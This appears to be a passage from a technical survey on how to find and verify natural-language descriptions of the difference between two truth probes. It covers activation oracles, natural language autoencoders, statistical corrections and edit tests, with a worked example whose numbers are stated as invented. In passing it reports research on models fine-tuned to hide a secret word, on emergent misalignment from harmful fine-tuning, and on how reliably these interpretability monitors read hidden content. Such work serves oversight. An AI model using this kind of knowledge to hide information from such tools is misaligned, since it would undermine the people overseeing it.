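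Probe B has weights v = (1, 0), so its score is τ + n. If people could check only statements with a neutral tone, where n is close to 0, A and B would both be right about all of them. Across the whole range of texts, very formal or informal wording can outweigh truth in B's score, and the probes disagree on 31% of statements.

The difference direction is d = u − v = (0, −1), and the difference between the two scores is −n, so the probes differ only in how they respond to formality. But d does not point along the formality direction, which is (1, 1) because more formal wording raises both entries of the activation equally. The pattern of the difference, Σd = (−4, −4), does lie on that line. Its sign is negative because A gives informal texts a higher score than B does. A tool that described d itself would describe a vector 45 degrees away from this pattern.

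Another reason to distrust d is that it depends on how each probe's weights are scaled. Doubling all the weights of a probe with no offset changes d but none of the probe's verdicts, so the disagreement set stays the same. The weights above are scaled so that truth counts equally in both scores. If both directions had length 1, the difference between the scores would be −0.29τ − n, which depends partly on truth.

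Average activations avoid this problem because they depend only on the verdicts. The texts that A classifies as true and B as false have an average activation of (−1.28, −2.28), and those with the opposite verdicts average (1.28, 2.28). The first average minus the second is (−2.56, −4.56). This vector mixes informality with truth because A classifies every disputed statement correctly, so the first group is all true and the second all false. Holding A's verdict fixed removes truth from the difference here. Among the statements that A classifies as true, the average for those B classifies as false minus the average for those B classifies as true is (−3.30, −3.30), which is purely informality.

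| Vector | Value in the example | What it points along |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of weights, d | (0, −1) | Neither truth nor formality |
| Pattern of the difference, Σd | (−4, −4) | Formality |
| Difference of averages, one signed half minus the other | (−2.56, −4.56) | Formality mixed with truth |
| Difference of averages, A's verdict fixed at "true" | (−3.30, −3.30) | Formality |
| Difference of averages, B's verdict fixed at "true" | (−0.74, 1.26) | Formality mixed with truth |

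The last two rows differ because A is the accurate probe. Someone who doesn't know which probe is accurate can compute and describe both.

One can compute a pattern without building the covariance matrix Σ. For each text, one subtracts the averages from the activation and from the difference between the two scores, then multiplies them. The pattern is the average of these products over all texts. Multiplying by Σ also shrinks the weights on directions along which activations barely vary, where *Pretty Linear Liars* found that unregularized probes pick up noise.

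A feature that reverses a probe's verdicts is harder to capture. In the first version of the running example, both signed halves have the same share of negated statements, so subtracting one half's average from the other's cancels out negation. The pattern doesn't capture negation either. If the probes differ along the polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues, the pattern points along that direction too. Subtracting the average of the agreement set from the average of the disagreement set gives a vector that contains negation itself.

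### Labelling a direction by its top-scoring texts

The oldest automatic way of describing a direction uses only texts. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI collected the passages that most strongly activated single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and had another model summarize what each neuron's passages had in common. Other researchers later did the same for sparse autoencoder features.

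Researchers score such a label by how well someone who has read only the label could predict where the direction is active in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites a caveat by Bills and colleagues that a label can score well by describing something that is only correlated with what the direction responds to. A label with a high score may therefore fail when the data change.

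Researchers have scaled the method up to millions of features, but the labels still vary in quality. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, before using them. The model scored whether a feature's top texts shared a coherent pattern, whether the label was specific, and whether the examples consistently supported it. Some labels that passed were still imprecise. One feature was labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but in its top texts the activation always peaked on the word "forever".

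A researcher could apply this method to two probes by ranking texts by their score along d. The probes may still agree on some of the top texts, since they disagree only when |d·h| is greater than |s·h|. In the formality example, the texts with the highest scores along d are the most informal ones. Half of these are true, and the probes disagree on them, but both probes correctly classify the other half as false. A label based on the top texts would correctly identify informality as the difference, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the probes disagree on all informal texts.

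Scoring a label against d·h can also reject a good description. In the first version of the running example, d·h is positive for half of the disputed negated statements and negative for the other half. "Contains a negation" would therefore predict d·h about as well as a random guess, even though its validity is 0.61. It seems better to rank texts and score labels by |d·h| − |s·h|, which is positive exactly when the probes disagree. The method is then very close to comparing the two sets of texts directly, and it also needs disputed examples.

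### Activation oracles

Other tools take the vector itself as input. An activation oracle is a language model that can read activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), such as what tone the assistant should take;
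- yes-or-no classification questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and "Is this statement true?";
- predicting the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle receives.

The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

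h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources, including differences between activations, but it also discards the vector's length. If two probes differed only by a little noise, the oracle would receive that noise at the same strength as a large difference and still produce a fluent answer.

The main test used 20 versions of a model that researchers had fine-tuned to play the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle that had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's on the same prompt. It identified what the fine-tuning had taught about as well as earlier methods did.

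An advantage of an oracle is that the researcher can ask it specific questions, such as whether the vector relates to grammar or topic. But she should avoid asking it about truth, because the oracle learned to judge truth from labelled statements and would act as a third truth detector.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits the training to information that researchers can label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to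 rebuild the activation. It has the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a linear map that turns its internal state into the estimate.

Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions.

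This reward does not require the text to be readable English. The researchers also found that training was unstable when it started from two copies of the model, because the verbalizer had never received an activation as an input word and produced nonsense. They therefore began with a warm start, in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarized the text leading up to each activation, and both halves of the NLA learned to translate between activations and summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had learned in the warm start.

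The researchers measured reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For NLAs of Claude models, it was around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. The researchers have also released NLAs for several open models.

The researchers found some evidence that the descriptions are connected to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the NLA's description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse references, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then no longer ended the line with "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house" instead. This experiment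 turned a difference between two descriptions into a vector. Describing the difference between two probes would require the reverse, turning a vector into words.

### A test on differences between activations

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this reverse step in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the released NLAs for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The NLAs had been trained only on single activations, so it was unclear whether their descriptions would still make sense for sums and differences of activations.

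The first experiment used word analogies, such as man is to king as woman is to queen. For each of 30,176 analogies, the researchers combined the words' activations (here, "king" minus "man" plus "woman") and gave the result to the verbalizer to describe. With activations read at the word itself, the target word, here "queen", appeared in 80–87% of descriptions, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared, while the two added words appeared in 27–34% and 45–78% of descriptions.

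A verbalizer might get "queen" from "woman" by association, without any arithmetic, so the researchers ran two controls. Descriptions that contained neither of the added words named the target even more often, in 91–95% of cases. In analogies where the verbalizer never produced the target from the third word alone, it did so from the combined vector 77–82% of the time. The results depended heavily on token position. A few tokens later, at the marker that gives the speaker's role, descriptions from all four models contained almost none of the words.

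This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that NLAs can describe a pure difference. A model's activations all share a large component. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of that component, so the result resembles an ordinary activation, whereas subtracting one activation from another removes it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues themselves say pure differences are probably unlike anything in the NLAs' training.

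They did test differences alone in the Taboo game. For each of 20 secret words, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same neutral prompt and had the verbalizer describe the result four times. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, often at tokens before the user's prompt, such as those in the system prompt. At any single token within the user's prompt, the chance that at least one of the four descriptions contained the word was mostly below 30%. Success did not increase steadily with model size, and the 12-billion-parameter model did worst.

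As a control, the researchers checked how often descriptions for one fine-tuned model contained another model's secret word. This was rare for most words, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared regardless of the model. Without the control, the researchers could easily have mistaken these for discoveries.

Fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that one word can't express. One test used models that others had fine-tuned on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, which can cause wider misbehaviour known as emergent misalignment. An AI agent read each method's output and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The comparison included the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method, one part of which is adding the difference vector to the model and examining the text it then writes. A baseline agent could only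 send up to five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models.

| Fine-tuning data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

On average, the NLA did better than prompting alone but worse than the other two methods. Its descriptions usually opened with a genre label such as "blog-style article tone", and only some of them mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning, in passing. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding. Two truth probes could easily differ in a broad way, for example if one of them tracks what a political party believes, so for comparing truth probes this discouraging result matters more than the encouraging Taboo result.

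Finally, the researchers trained two of the NLAs further on a mix of analogies and Taboo differences, with a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of descriptions that named the secret word of a fine-tuned model not used in this training rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, and wrong secret words stayed mostly below 2%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The same approach could be used with probes, given many pairs whose difference is already known, but it might not carry over to other kinds of difference.

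### A description can identify a vector without being true of it

In *natural language autoencoders*, its introduction to the method, Anthropic says the central difficulty is that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly. The company therefore counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

Šekrst and Geld argue that this tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description that says a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, the score would not drop if the second claim were deleted, or replaced with a false one whose wording leads to a similar vector. Reconstruction tests whether a text identifies a vector, much as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without explaining why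 Texas matters to the question.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor of one released natural language autoencoder (NLA) could identify the right description of an activation. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into a vector, and the test picked the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. It picked the correct description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of activations from other conversations. When the alternative differed from the original description in a single claim, for instance "copyright" instead of "trademark", it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

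The judge had advantages over a human reader, who has only the text. It had trained alongside the verbalizer and could compare its answers with the real activation. Poor results also don't seem to come from a private code between the two models, because paraphrasing a description did little damage. Still, the sample was only 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be 50% or more than 70%. The test also assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. If Denamganaï altered a claim that was already false, both versions were false and the judge could only guess, which would pull the result towards 50%.

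Verbalizers make false claims at a substantial rate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this rate hardly changed over training. For instance, given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA might name a source that the text never mentions. Claims about themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to be a reliable check on individual claims.

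An oracle can also fail to report information that its input contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word and found, contrary to their expectation, that this made the oracles worse at recovering the word from those models. In the clearest case, an ordinary oracle recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. Simple probes could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to report it. The effect was smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret. A verbalizer trained on activations in which some feature was always present could have a similar blind spot, so its failure to mention that feature would be weak evidence that the feature was absent.

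These problems matter less for two probes than for someone trying to learn a model's hidden intentions. Šekrst and Geld's main complaint is that the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses is least useful where no independent test exists. With two probes, the researcher has texts that the probes agree and disagree on, and she can measure the validity of "uses informal wording" on those texts without relying on reconstruction. The verbalizer then only has to propose descriptions, and a false one wastes some verifier calls. She can also use the texts to choose between similar plausible descriptions, such as "contains a negation" and "contains the word 'not'", since Denamganaï's result suggests that the verbalizer's preference between them is weak evidence.

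### Attempts to improve verbalizers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) changed how they trained an NLA of Qwen3-8B. They gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens. For a short final phase, they also had a language model judge the descriptions, rewarding true claims about the text and penalizing false ones. With these changes, the NLA did better than with the original procedure on most of their tests and made noticeably fewer false claims. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

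All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but the NLA's ability to report the historical period of a book, or the reasoning behind a mathematical answer, later fell even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces information useful to a human with information that helps the reconstructor more. Neither longer training nor the new recipe improved detection of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They also note other researchers' finding that NLAs and similar tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript when predicting how a model would respond to an edited prompt. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a verbalizer to predict how a probe would respond to an edited statement.

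One of their tests bears on whether to use vectors. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with the NLA's descriptions of its own activations than with the text. If two probes differed on a property like this, a model of that size might miss it when reading the disputed texts. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so with a strong proposer, comparing the texts may be enough without the verbalizer.

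Average activations also suit the new design better than weights do. A probe's weights exist only at the layer it reads, but a researcher can compute the difference between two sets' average activations at all 28 layers. In a separate variant, Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA partly on averages of up to 256 neighbouring activations. An average over many disputed statements differs from these, but that NLA may handle it better than one trained only on single activations.

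### Probe weights are not activations

None of the verbalizers described here were trained on probe weights, and no published study appears to have tested one on the difference between two truth probes. NLAs and oracles train on activations that a model produces while reading text, although oracles can accept other vectors. A weight vector need not resemble any activation, as the formality example shows, and a fluent description of one is not evidence that the verbalizer can interpret it.

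The nearest tested case is a verbalizer that Meng and colleagues trained to describe directions. Its input is a sparse autoencoder's decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction when a feature is on. They fine-tuned Gemma models on up to 48,000 pairs of directions and labels, then tested them on features outside the training data. The best model's description agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% of typical features and 56% of a group with especially reliable labels, compared with 1–2% for the same model without the training. It also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer. The labels came from top-scoring texts, and any errors in those labels also affect these figures.

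A decoder direction represents how the activation changes when the feature is present, so it is more like a pattern than like a probe's weights. The encoder's weights detect the feature, as a probe's weights do. If this verbalizer works on probes at all, it should therefore work better on Σd than on d, though nobody has checked.

Meng and colleagues also combined and reversed directions. Adding the directions for exhaustion and for deadlines gave "deadlines and exhaustion". Reversing a direction did not give the opposite meaning. "Lessons learned" became "lesson plan", and "recent events and time" became "dates and years". A description of what A responds to more than B therefore can't be inverted to describe what B responds to more than A, so the researcher should describe both the vector and its reverse.

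The analogy experiment, which added the difference between two words' activations to the activation of a third, suggests a way to avoid giving the verbalizer a difference alone. With two probes, the researcher could take the activation of an ordinary statement, add the difference between the two sets' average activations, and compare the verbalizer's descriptions before and after. The changed activation would keep the component that all activations share. She should repeat this with many statements and look for recurring themes, since a single description may contain invented details.

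She would also need to know what the verbalizer produces when there is nothing to find, which she could check by fitting two probes by the same method to different samples of the same data. The difference between them would be mostly noise, so she should discount any theme that appears both for that pair and for A and B, like "book" in the Taboo experiment. Testing the method where the answer is known would be just as useful. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' prompts about Alice produced probes that disagree only on texts about companies. If a verbalizer can't find companies in the difference between those probes, she has little reason to trust it on a pair whose difference nobody knows.

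## Whether a description names the cause or only a correlate

Suppose the search on the running example returns "contains a negation", which fits 96% of the statements on which the probes disagree and 35% of those on which they agree. This result could have three problems, and each needs its own check. The gap could be due to chance if the proposer tried many descriptions. It could also be real even though negation has no effect on the probes, for instance if the negated statements in the collection are also longer and the length causes the disagreement. And a description that names a real cause may still miss the disagreements that matter most.

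### Descriptions that fit by luck

A description that is equally common in the two sets still passes a significance test at the 0.05 threshold one time in twenty. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues proposed 60 candidate descriptions for each problem. If none of the 60 were more common in one set than the other, three would pass on average, and the chance of at least one passing would be about 95%. At the threshold of 0.001 that D5 uses, the expected number of false findings drops to 0.06.

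The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of candidates. With 60 candidates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0008, which keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%. However, many true descriptions also fail this stricter test.

A researcher who can tolerate a few errors in a long list can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the candidates by p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large), smallest first. It then finds the last candidate whose p-value is at most i·q/M, where i is the candidate's position in the list, M is the number of candidates and q is the false discovery rate the researcher accepts. It reports that candidate and all those before it.

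With 60 candidates and q = 0.05, the first five limits are 0.0008, 0.0017, 0.0025, 0.0033 and 0.0042. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0020, 0.0031 and 0.0200, and the rest are above 0.05. The procedure reports the first four. Bonferroni would report only the first, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would report all five.

These corrections assume that the test uses statements the proposer has not seen, and that M includes every candidate the researcher tried, even those she dropped early. It is safer to put all versions of a fact in the same half of the data, either exploration or validation. If the proposer reads "Paris is in France" and the validation half contains "Paris is not in France", the two halves are not independent.

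A simple check on the whole procedure is to label 250 of the 1,000 statements "disputed" at random and run the search again. Any description it returns is false, because the labels were assigned at random.

### Two pipelines that control false findings

Two groups built such controls into systems that describe the behaviour of language models. Neither group worked on truth probes.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, wanted to describe how a change to a model, such as fine-tuning, alters what it writes. They grouped prompts by subject and collected answers from the original and the changed model. For each group, GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and wrote one hypothesis about the difference. A cheaper model then received the hypothesis and a single new answer, without being told which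 model had written it, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched the original model. They tested whether these ratings separated the two models better than chance, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with q = 0.05 to decide which hypotheses passed. All answers to the same prompt were kept on the same side of the split.

On a set of 135 prompt groups about personality and values, the number of hypotheses that passed fell with the size of the change:

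- 108 for a Llama model further trained on another model's reasoning,
- 41 for a model in which the researchers had edited ten individual facts,
- none for a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

The last result is a useful control, because testing 135 useless hypotheses at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have produced about seven false positives. Forgetting Harry Potter may still have had side effects, though. When the prompts were unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 hypotheses passed, and they described incomplete or wrong answers. The effect was weak, with an average AUROC of 0.59.

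For the model with edited facts, an average of 29 hypotheses passed with one verifier, and 14 and 17 with two others. A description that fails may therefore be true but too hard for the verifier to apply, so a plausible description is worth testing with a second verifier before discarding it.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often language models' claims about other models are false. The tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English, and finding when a model answers without hedging. An AI agent proposed patterns, and the researchers retested each one on 100 new queries. Averaged over the tasks, the methods that relied on the agent's judgment without a statistical test had false discovery rates between about 0.4 and 0.95.

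Their correction for testing many candidate descriptions uses e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect, so a large value is evidence of an effect. It is like the money a gambler has after starting with $1 and betting that the effect is real. Researchers can multiply e-values from successive batches of data, so they can collect more statements whenever they like. With p-values, collecting data until the result looks significant inflates the error rate. The correction's guarantee also holds however much the candidates overlap, as "contains a negation" and "contains the word 'not'" do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure's guarantee does not cover every kind of overlap.

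Adding this correction to the existing methods brought their false discovery rates down to about the target of 0.1, but they made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. One reason is that the researcher has to fix the number of candidates beforehand. The group's own method, DISCO, uses the number it actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it limits what the agent knows about the results so far when it chooses what to test next. These are the averages per run on the text tasks:

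| Method | Patterns reported | Held up on fresh queries | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.27 |
| Investigator agent with the correction | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Fixed evidence threshold for each pattern | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.01 |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 0.00 |

The fixed threshold did as well as DISCO here, although it does not adjust for the number of candidates and let through too many false findings in simulations. Most of the improvement on these tasks may therefore come from testing each pattern properly on new data rather than from the particular correction.

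This design would suit two probes well, since running them on new statements takes little compute. A language model could write new statements that fit each description, and the researcher could count how often the probes disagree on them. Madras and colleagues warn that a finding may not hold for prompts generated in a different way, so she should repeat the count on real statements.

### Descriptions that pass and still miss the cause

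A description can pass all of these tests without naming the cause. Pope and colleagues tested their pipeline on differences they had created themselves by telling one copy of a model to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as being a Hindu. The instruction was the only difference between the copies. Nearly every prompt group produced a hypothesis that passed, but only 65% of the groups produced one that named the trait. The hypotheses that missed the trait mostly described related but vaguer differences, and they still separated the copies with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. The researchers say that a passing hypothesis need not be causally accurate in every clause.

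A description that names only a correlate may even point the wrong way in other data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) examines a finding by earlier methods that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a speech in the US Congress as Republican. The phrase is associated with the majority party, so the effect reverses when the majority changes. The finding was significant and accurate only because one party held the majority when most of the speeches were given, and more data of the same kind would have made it look more certain.

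### The edit test

In the running example, the probes disagree on 10 of the 500 affirmative statements (2%) and 240 of the 500 negated ones (48%). A more direct test of whether negation causes the disagreement is to rewrite each affirmative statement as a negation and run both probes again. If negation is the cause, disagreement on these statements should rise from 2% to about 48%. If it stays near 2%, the negated statements in the collection have some other property that separates the probes.

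Any rewriting might disturb the probes, so she also needs a control, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and adds no negation. Adding "not" also turns true statements false and false ones true, so a second control should change the truth of a statement in some other way. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, like the rest of the example):

| Version | Example | Share on which the probes disagree |
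|---|---|---|
| Original | The city of Paris is in France | 2% |
| Paraphrase | Paris is a city in France | 3% |
| Different fact | The city of Paris is in Spain | 2% |
| Negated | The city of Paris is not in France | 47% |

Here the effect of negation is about 44 percentage points, the difference between the negated versions and the paraphrases. If the rate had risen only to 20%, negation would be only part of the cause, and the original negated statements would have something else in common, such as their subject.

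People know the answers for these affirmative statements, so she can also break the result down by truth. In the version of the example where probe B is right and probe A is biased toward affirmative statements, A classifies nearly every negated statement as false. The probes would then disagree on 96% of the statements that the edit made true and on almost none of those it made false. If A instead reverses its classification of some negated statements, the two rates would be about equal. The test needs no labels for statements that people can't judge.

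*Probing the Geometry of Truth* and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* report closely related tests on real probes, comparing affirmative and negated versions of the same facts. The results depended on the model and the layer.

*Represented but misread* (2026) shows that training a model further can also change the result. It measures d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average scores of true and false statements, which is negative when false statements score higher. On negated statements about geography, a probe trained on simple statements had a d′ of −1.28 in the base version of OLMo 2 and −1.43 in the base version of Apertus. After both models were fine-tuned on example answers, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. The paper's explanation is that the base models' truth direction encoded whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not".

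However, *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that negating a set of true and false statements did not change the accuracy of probes. Other changes to the statements tended to lower accuracy when they raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. This is a good reason to use the paraphrase control, since two probes may disagree on an awkward rewrite simply because it is unusual. Because the results on negation are mixed, a researcher has to run the edit test on her own two probes, at the layer they read, rather than rely on the literature.

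### Edits that change too much

For statements as simple as "The city of Paris is in France", a short program can insert the "not". For most other texts and properties, a language model has to do the rewriting, and it usually changes other things too. Some of these changes are unavoidable. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a man and his son, where replacing "man" with "woman" also requires changing "his" to "her".

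Other changes are mistakes or habits of the rewriter. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel many of them while studying reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. They asked GPT-4o to change one property of a text and nothing else, but it also corrected typos. They therefore had it rewrite each text twice, first to change the property and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Typos no longer affect the comparison because they have been corrected in both rewrites.

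To test this, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Whether a review begins with a vowel should not affect its score. One such review scored −7.6 in its original form, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, and −5.6 after GPT-4o changed it back. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from the first method moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

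The same method should work for two probes. Suppose the rewriter turns "The city of Paris is in France" into "Paris is not in France", and then rewrites that as "Paris is in France". The first rewrite also drops "the city of", but the last two sentences differ only in the word "not".

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of mistake in both directions, which isn't always true. It may turn "Paris has some old bridges" into "Paris doesn't have any old bridges" and then into "Paris has old bridges", so "any" appears only in the negated version. The method also assumes that the mistakes shift the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the property. A yes-or-no outcome such as "the probes disagree" can easily break this assumption, because a small shift changes the outcome only near a threshold. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of rewrites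 is subjective, and recommend reading some of them. They also note that adding a property can have a larger or smaller effect than removing it, so both are worth testing.

Edits can produce descriptions as well as test them. Kalibhat and colleagues had a language model add, remove or replace one concept at a time in a prompt, recorded which edits produced a chosen behaviour, and had another model summarize the successful and unsuccessful kinds of edit. Edits that followed the summaries succeeded 1.86 times as often on average. The researchers found, for example, that adding irrelevant variables to a mathematics problem confused GPT-5 but hardly affected three other models. With two probes, the chosen behaviour would be that the probes disagree after the edit, which a computer can check without labels. Nobody seems to have tried this, but the resulting descriptions would have the advantage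 of being based on interventions from the start.

### Changing the activation

A researcher can also leave the text alone and change the activation. If a sparse autoencoder has a feature with direction w, and the feature has the value f on a statement, removing it changes the two probes' scores to

u·h − f(u·w)

v·h − f(v·w)

Suppose A's score is 1.0 and B's is −0.5, f is 2, u·w is 0.1 and v·w is −0.4. Removing the feature changes the scores to 0.8 and 0.3, so both probes classify the statement as true. Repeating this for all disputed statements shows how much of the disagreement depends on the feature. Since the probes read this activation directly, the calculation is exact and doesn't require running the language model again.

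This shows that the direction w matters to the probes, but not that the feature's name is right. How neatly a feature picks out a concept is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied features in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Removing such a feature weakened the model's preference for that name, but with fifteen of them removed the model was still right on 98% of prompts. More selective features tended to have smaller causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. When the prompts changed in style, the features still responded to the same names, but their effects on the answer became much weaker. This is a single study of a small, old model on one task, so the numbers may not carry over, but it is a reason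 not to assume that a well-named feature is a cause.

Negation is particularly hard to test with this method. In the model of activations that Bürger and colleagues proposed, negation flips the sign of the activation's component along the polarity-sensitive truth direction. The flip happens before a probe reads the activation, so removing a "negation" feature at that point would not undo it, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that negation is irrelevant. She would have to intervene earlier, for example by replacing the activation at the word "not" in an early layer and letting the language model compute the rest, so it is simpler to edit the text.

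### When two descriptions fit equally well

Suppose that in the running example every negated statement has more than seven words and every affirmative one has seven or fewer. The descriptions "contains a negation" and "has more than seven words" then fit exactly the same statements, so both have a validity of 0.61 and pass every held-out test on this collection, however large the collection is.

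Pope and colleagues removed near-duplicate hypotheses by comparing the ratings that each pair received on the same texts. This comparison can also reveal descriptions that differ in meaning but get nearly identical ratings, in which case the ratings can't show which one names the cause.

If the overlap were only partial, the researcher could compare statements of the same length. Sengupta and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical study in which longer arguments turn out to be more persuasive. In their example, the longer arguments also contain more citations, and after the scientist controls for citations, the effect of length shrinks but doesn't disappear. Where the overlap is complete, there are no statements of the same length to compare, so she has to write them. "Paris is not in France" is short and negated, while "The large and very old city of Paris is in France" is long and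 affirmative. The rival explanations predict different rates of disagreement on them:

| Statements | If negation is the cause | If length is the cause | If it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short affirmative | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Long affirmative | 2% | 48% | 2% |
| Short negated | 48% | 2% | 2% |
| Long negated | 48% | 48% | 48% |

The original collection contains only short affirmative and long negated statements, on which all three columns agree. A few hundred short negated and long affirmative statements would be enough to distinguish the cause from the correlate.

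This problem has come up before in work on truth probes. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes probes trained to recognize likely text instead of true text. They were accurate on translations from Spanish, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95, and worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tended to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses test sets built to separate a probe's target from a particular confounder. One truth probe scored 0.982 on the test for likelihood and 0.070 on the test for compliance, so the first test alone would have been very misleading. Both studies required knowing which statements were true. Finding out whether two probes disagree because a statement is negated or because it is longer requires only the probes' verdicts, since it doesn't matter which probe is right.

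### What a good description leaves out

"Contains a negation" covers 96% of the disputed statements in the running example, but this overstates how much negation explains, because the probes would disagree on some negated statements anyway. The researcher can measure this by removing the "not" from all 500 negated statements and running the probes again. If the probes still disagree on 10 of them, negation accounts for 230 of the 250 disagreements, or 92%. If they still disagree on 150, it accounts for only 90, or 36%, even though the coverage is still 96%.

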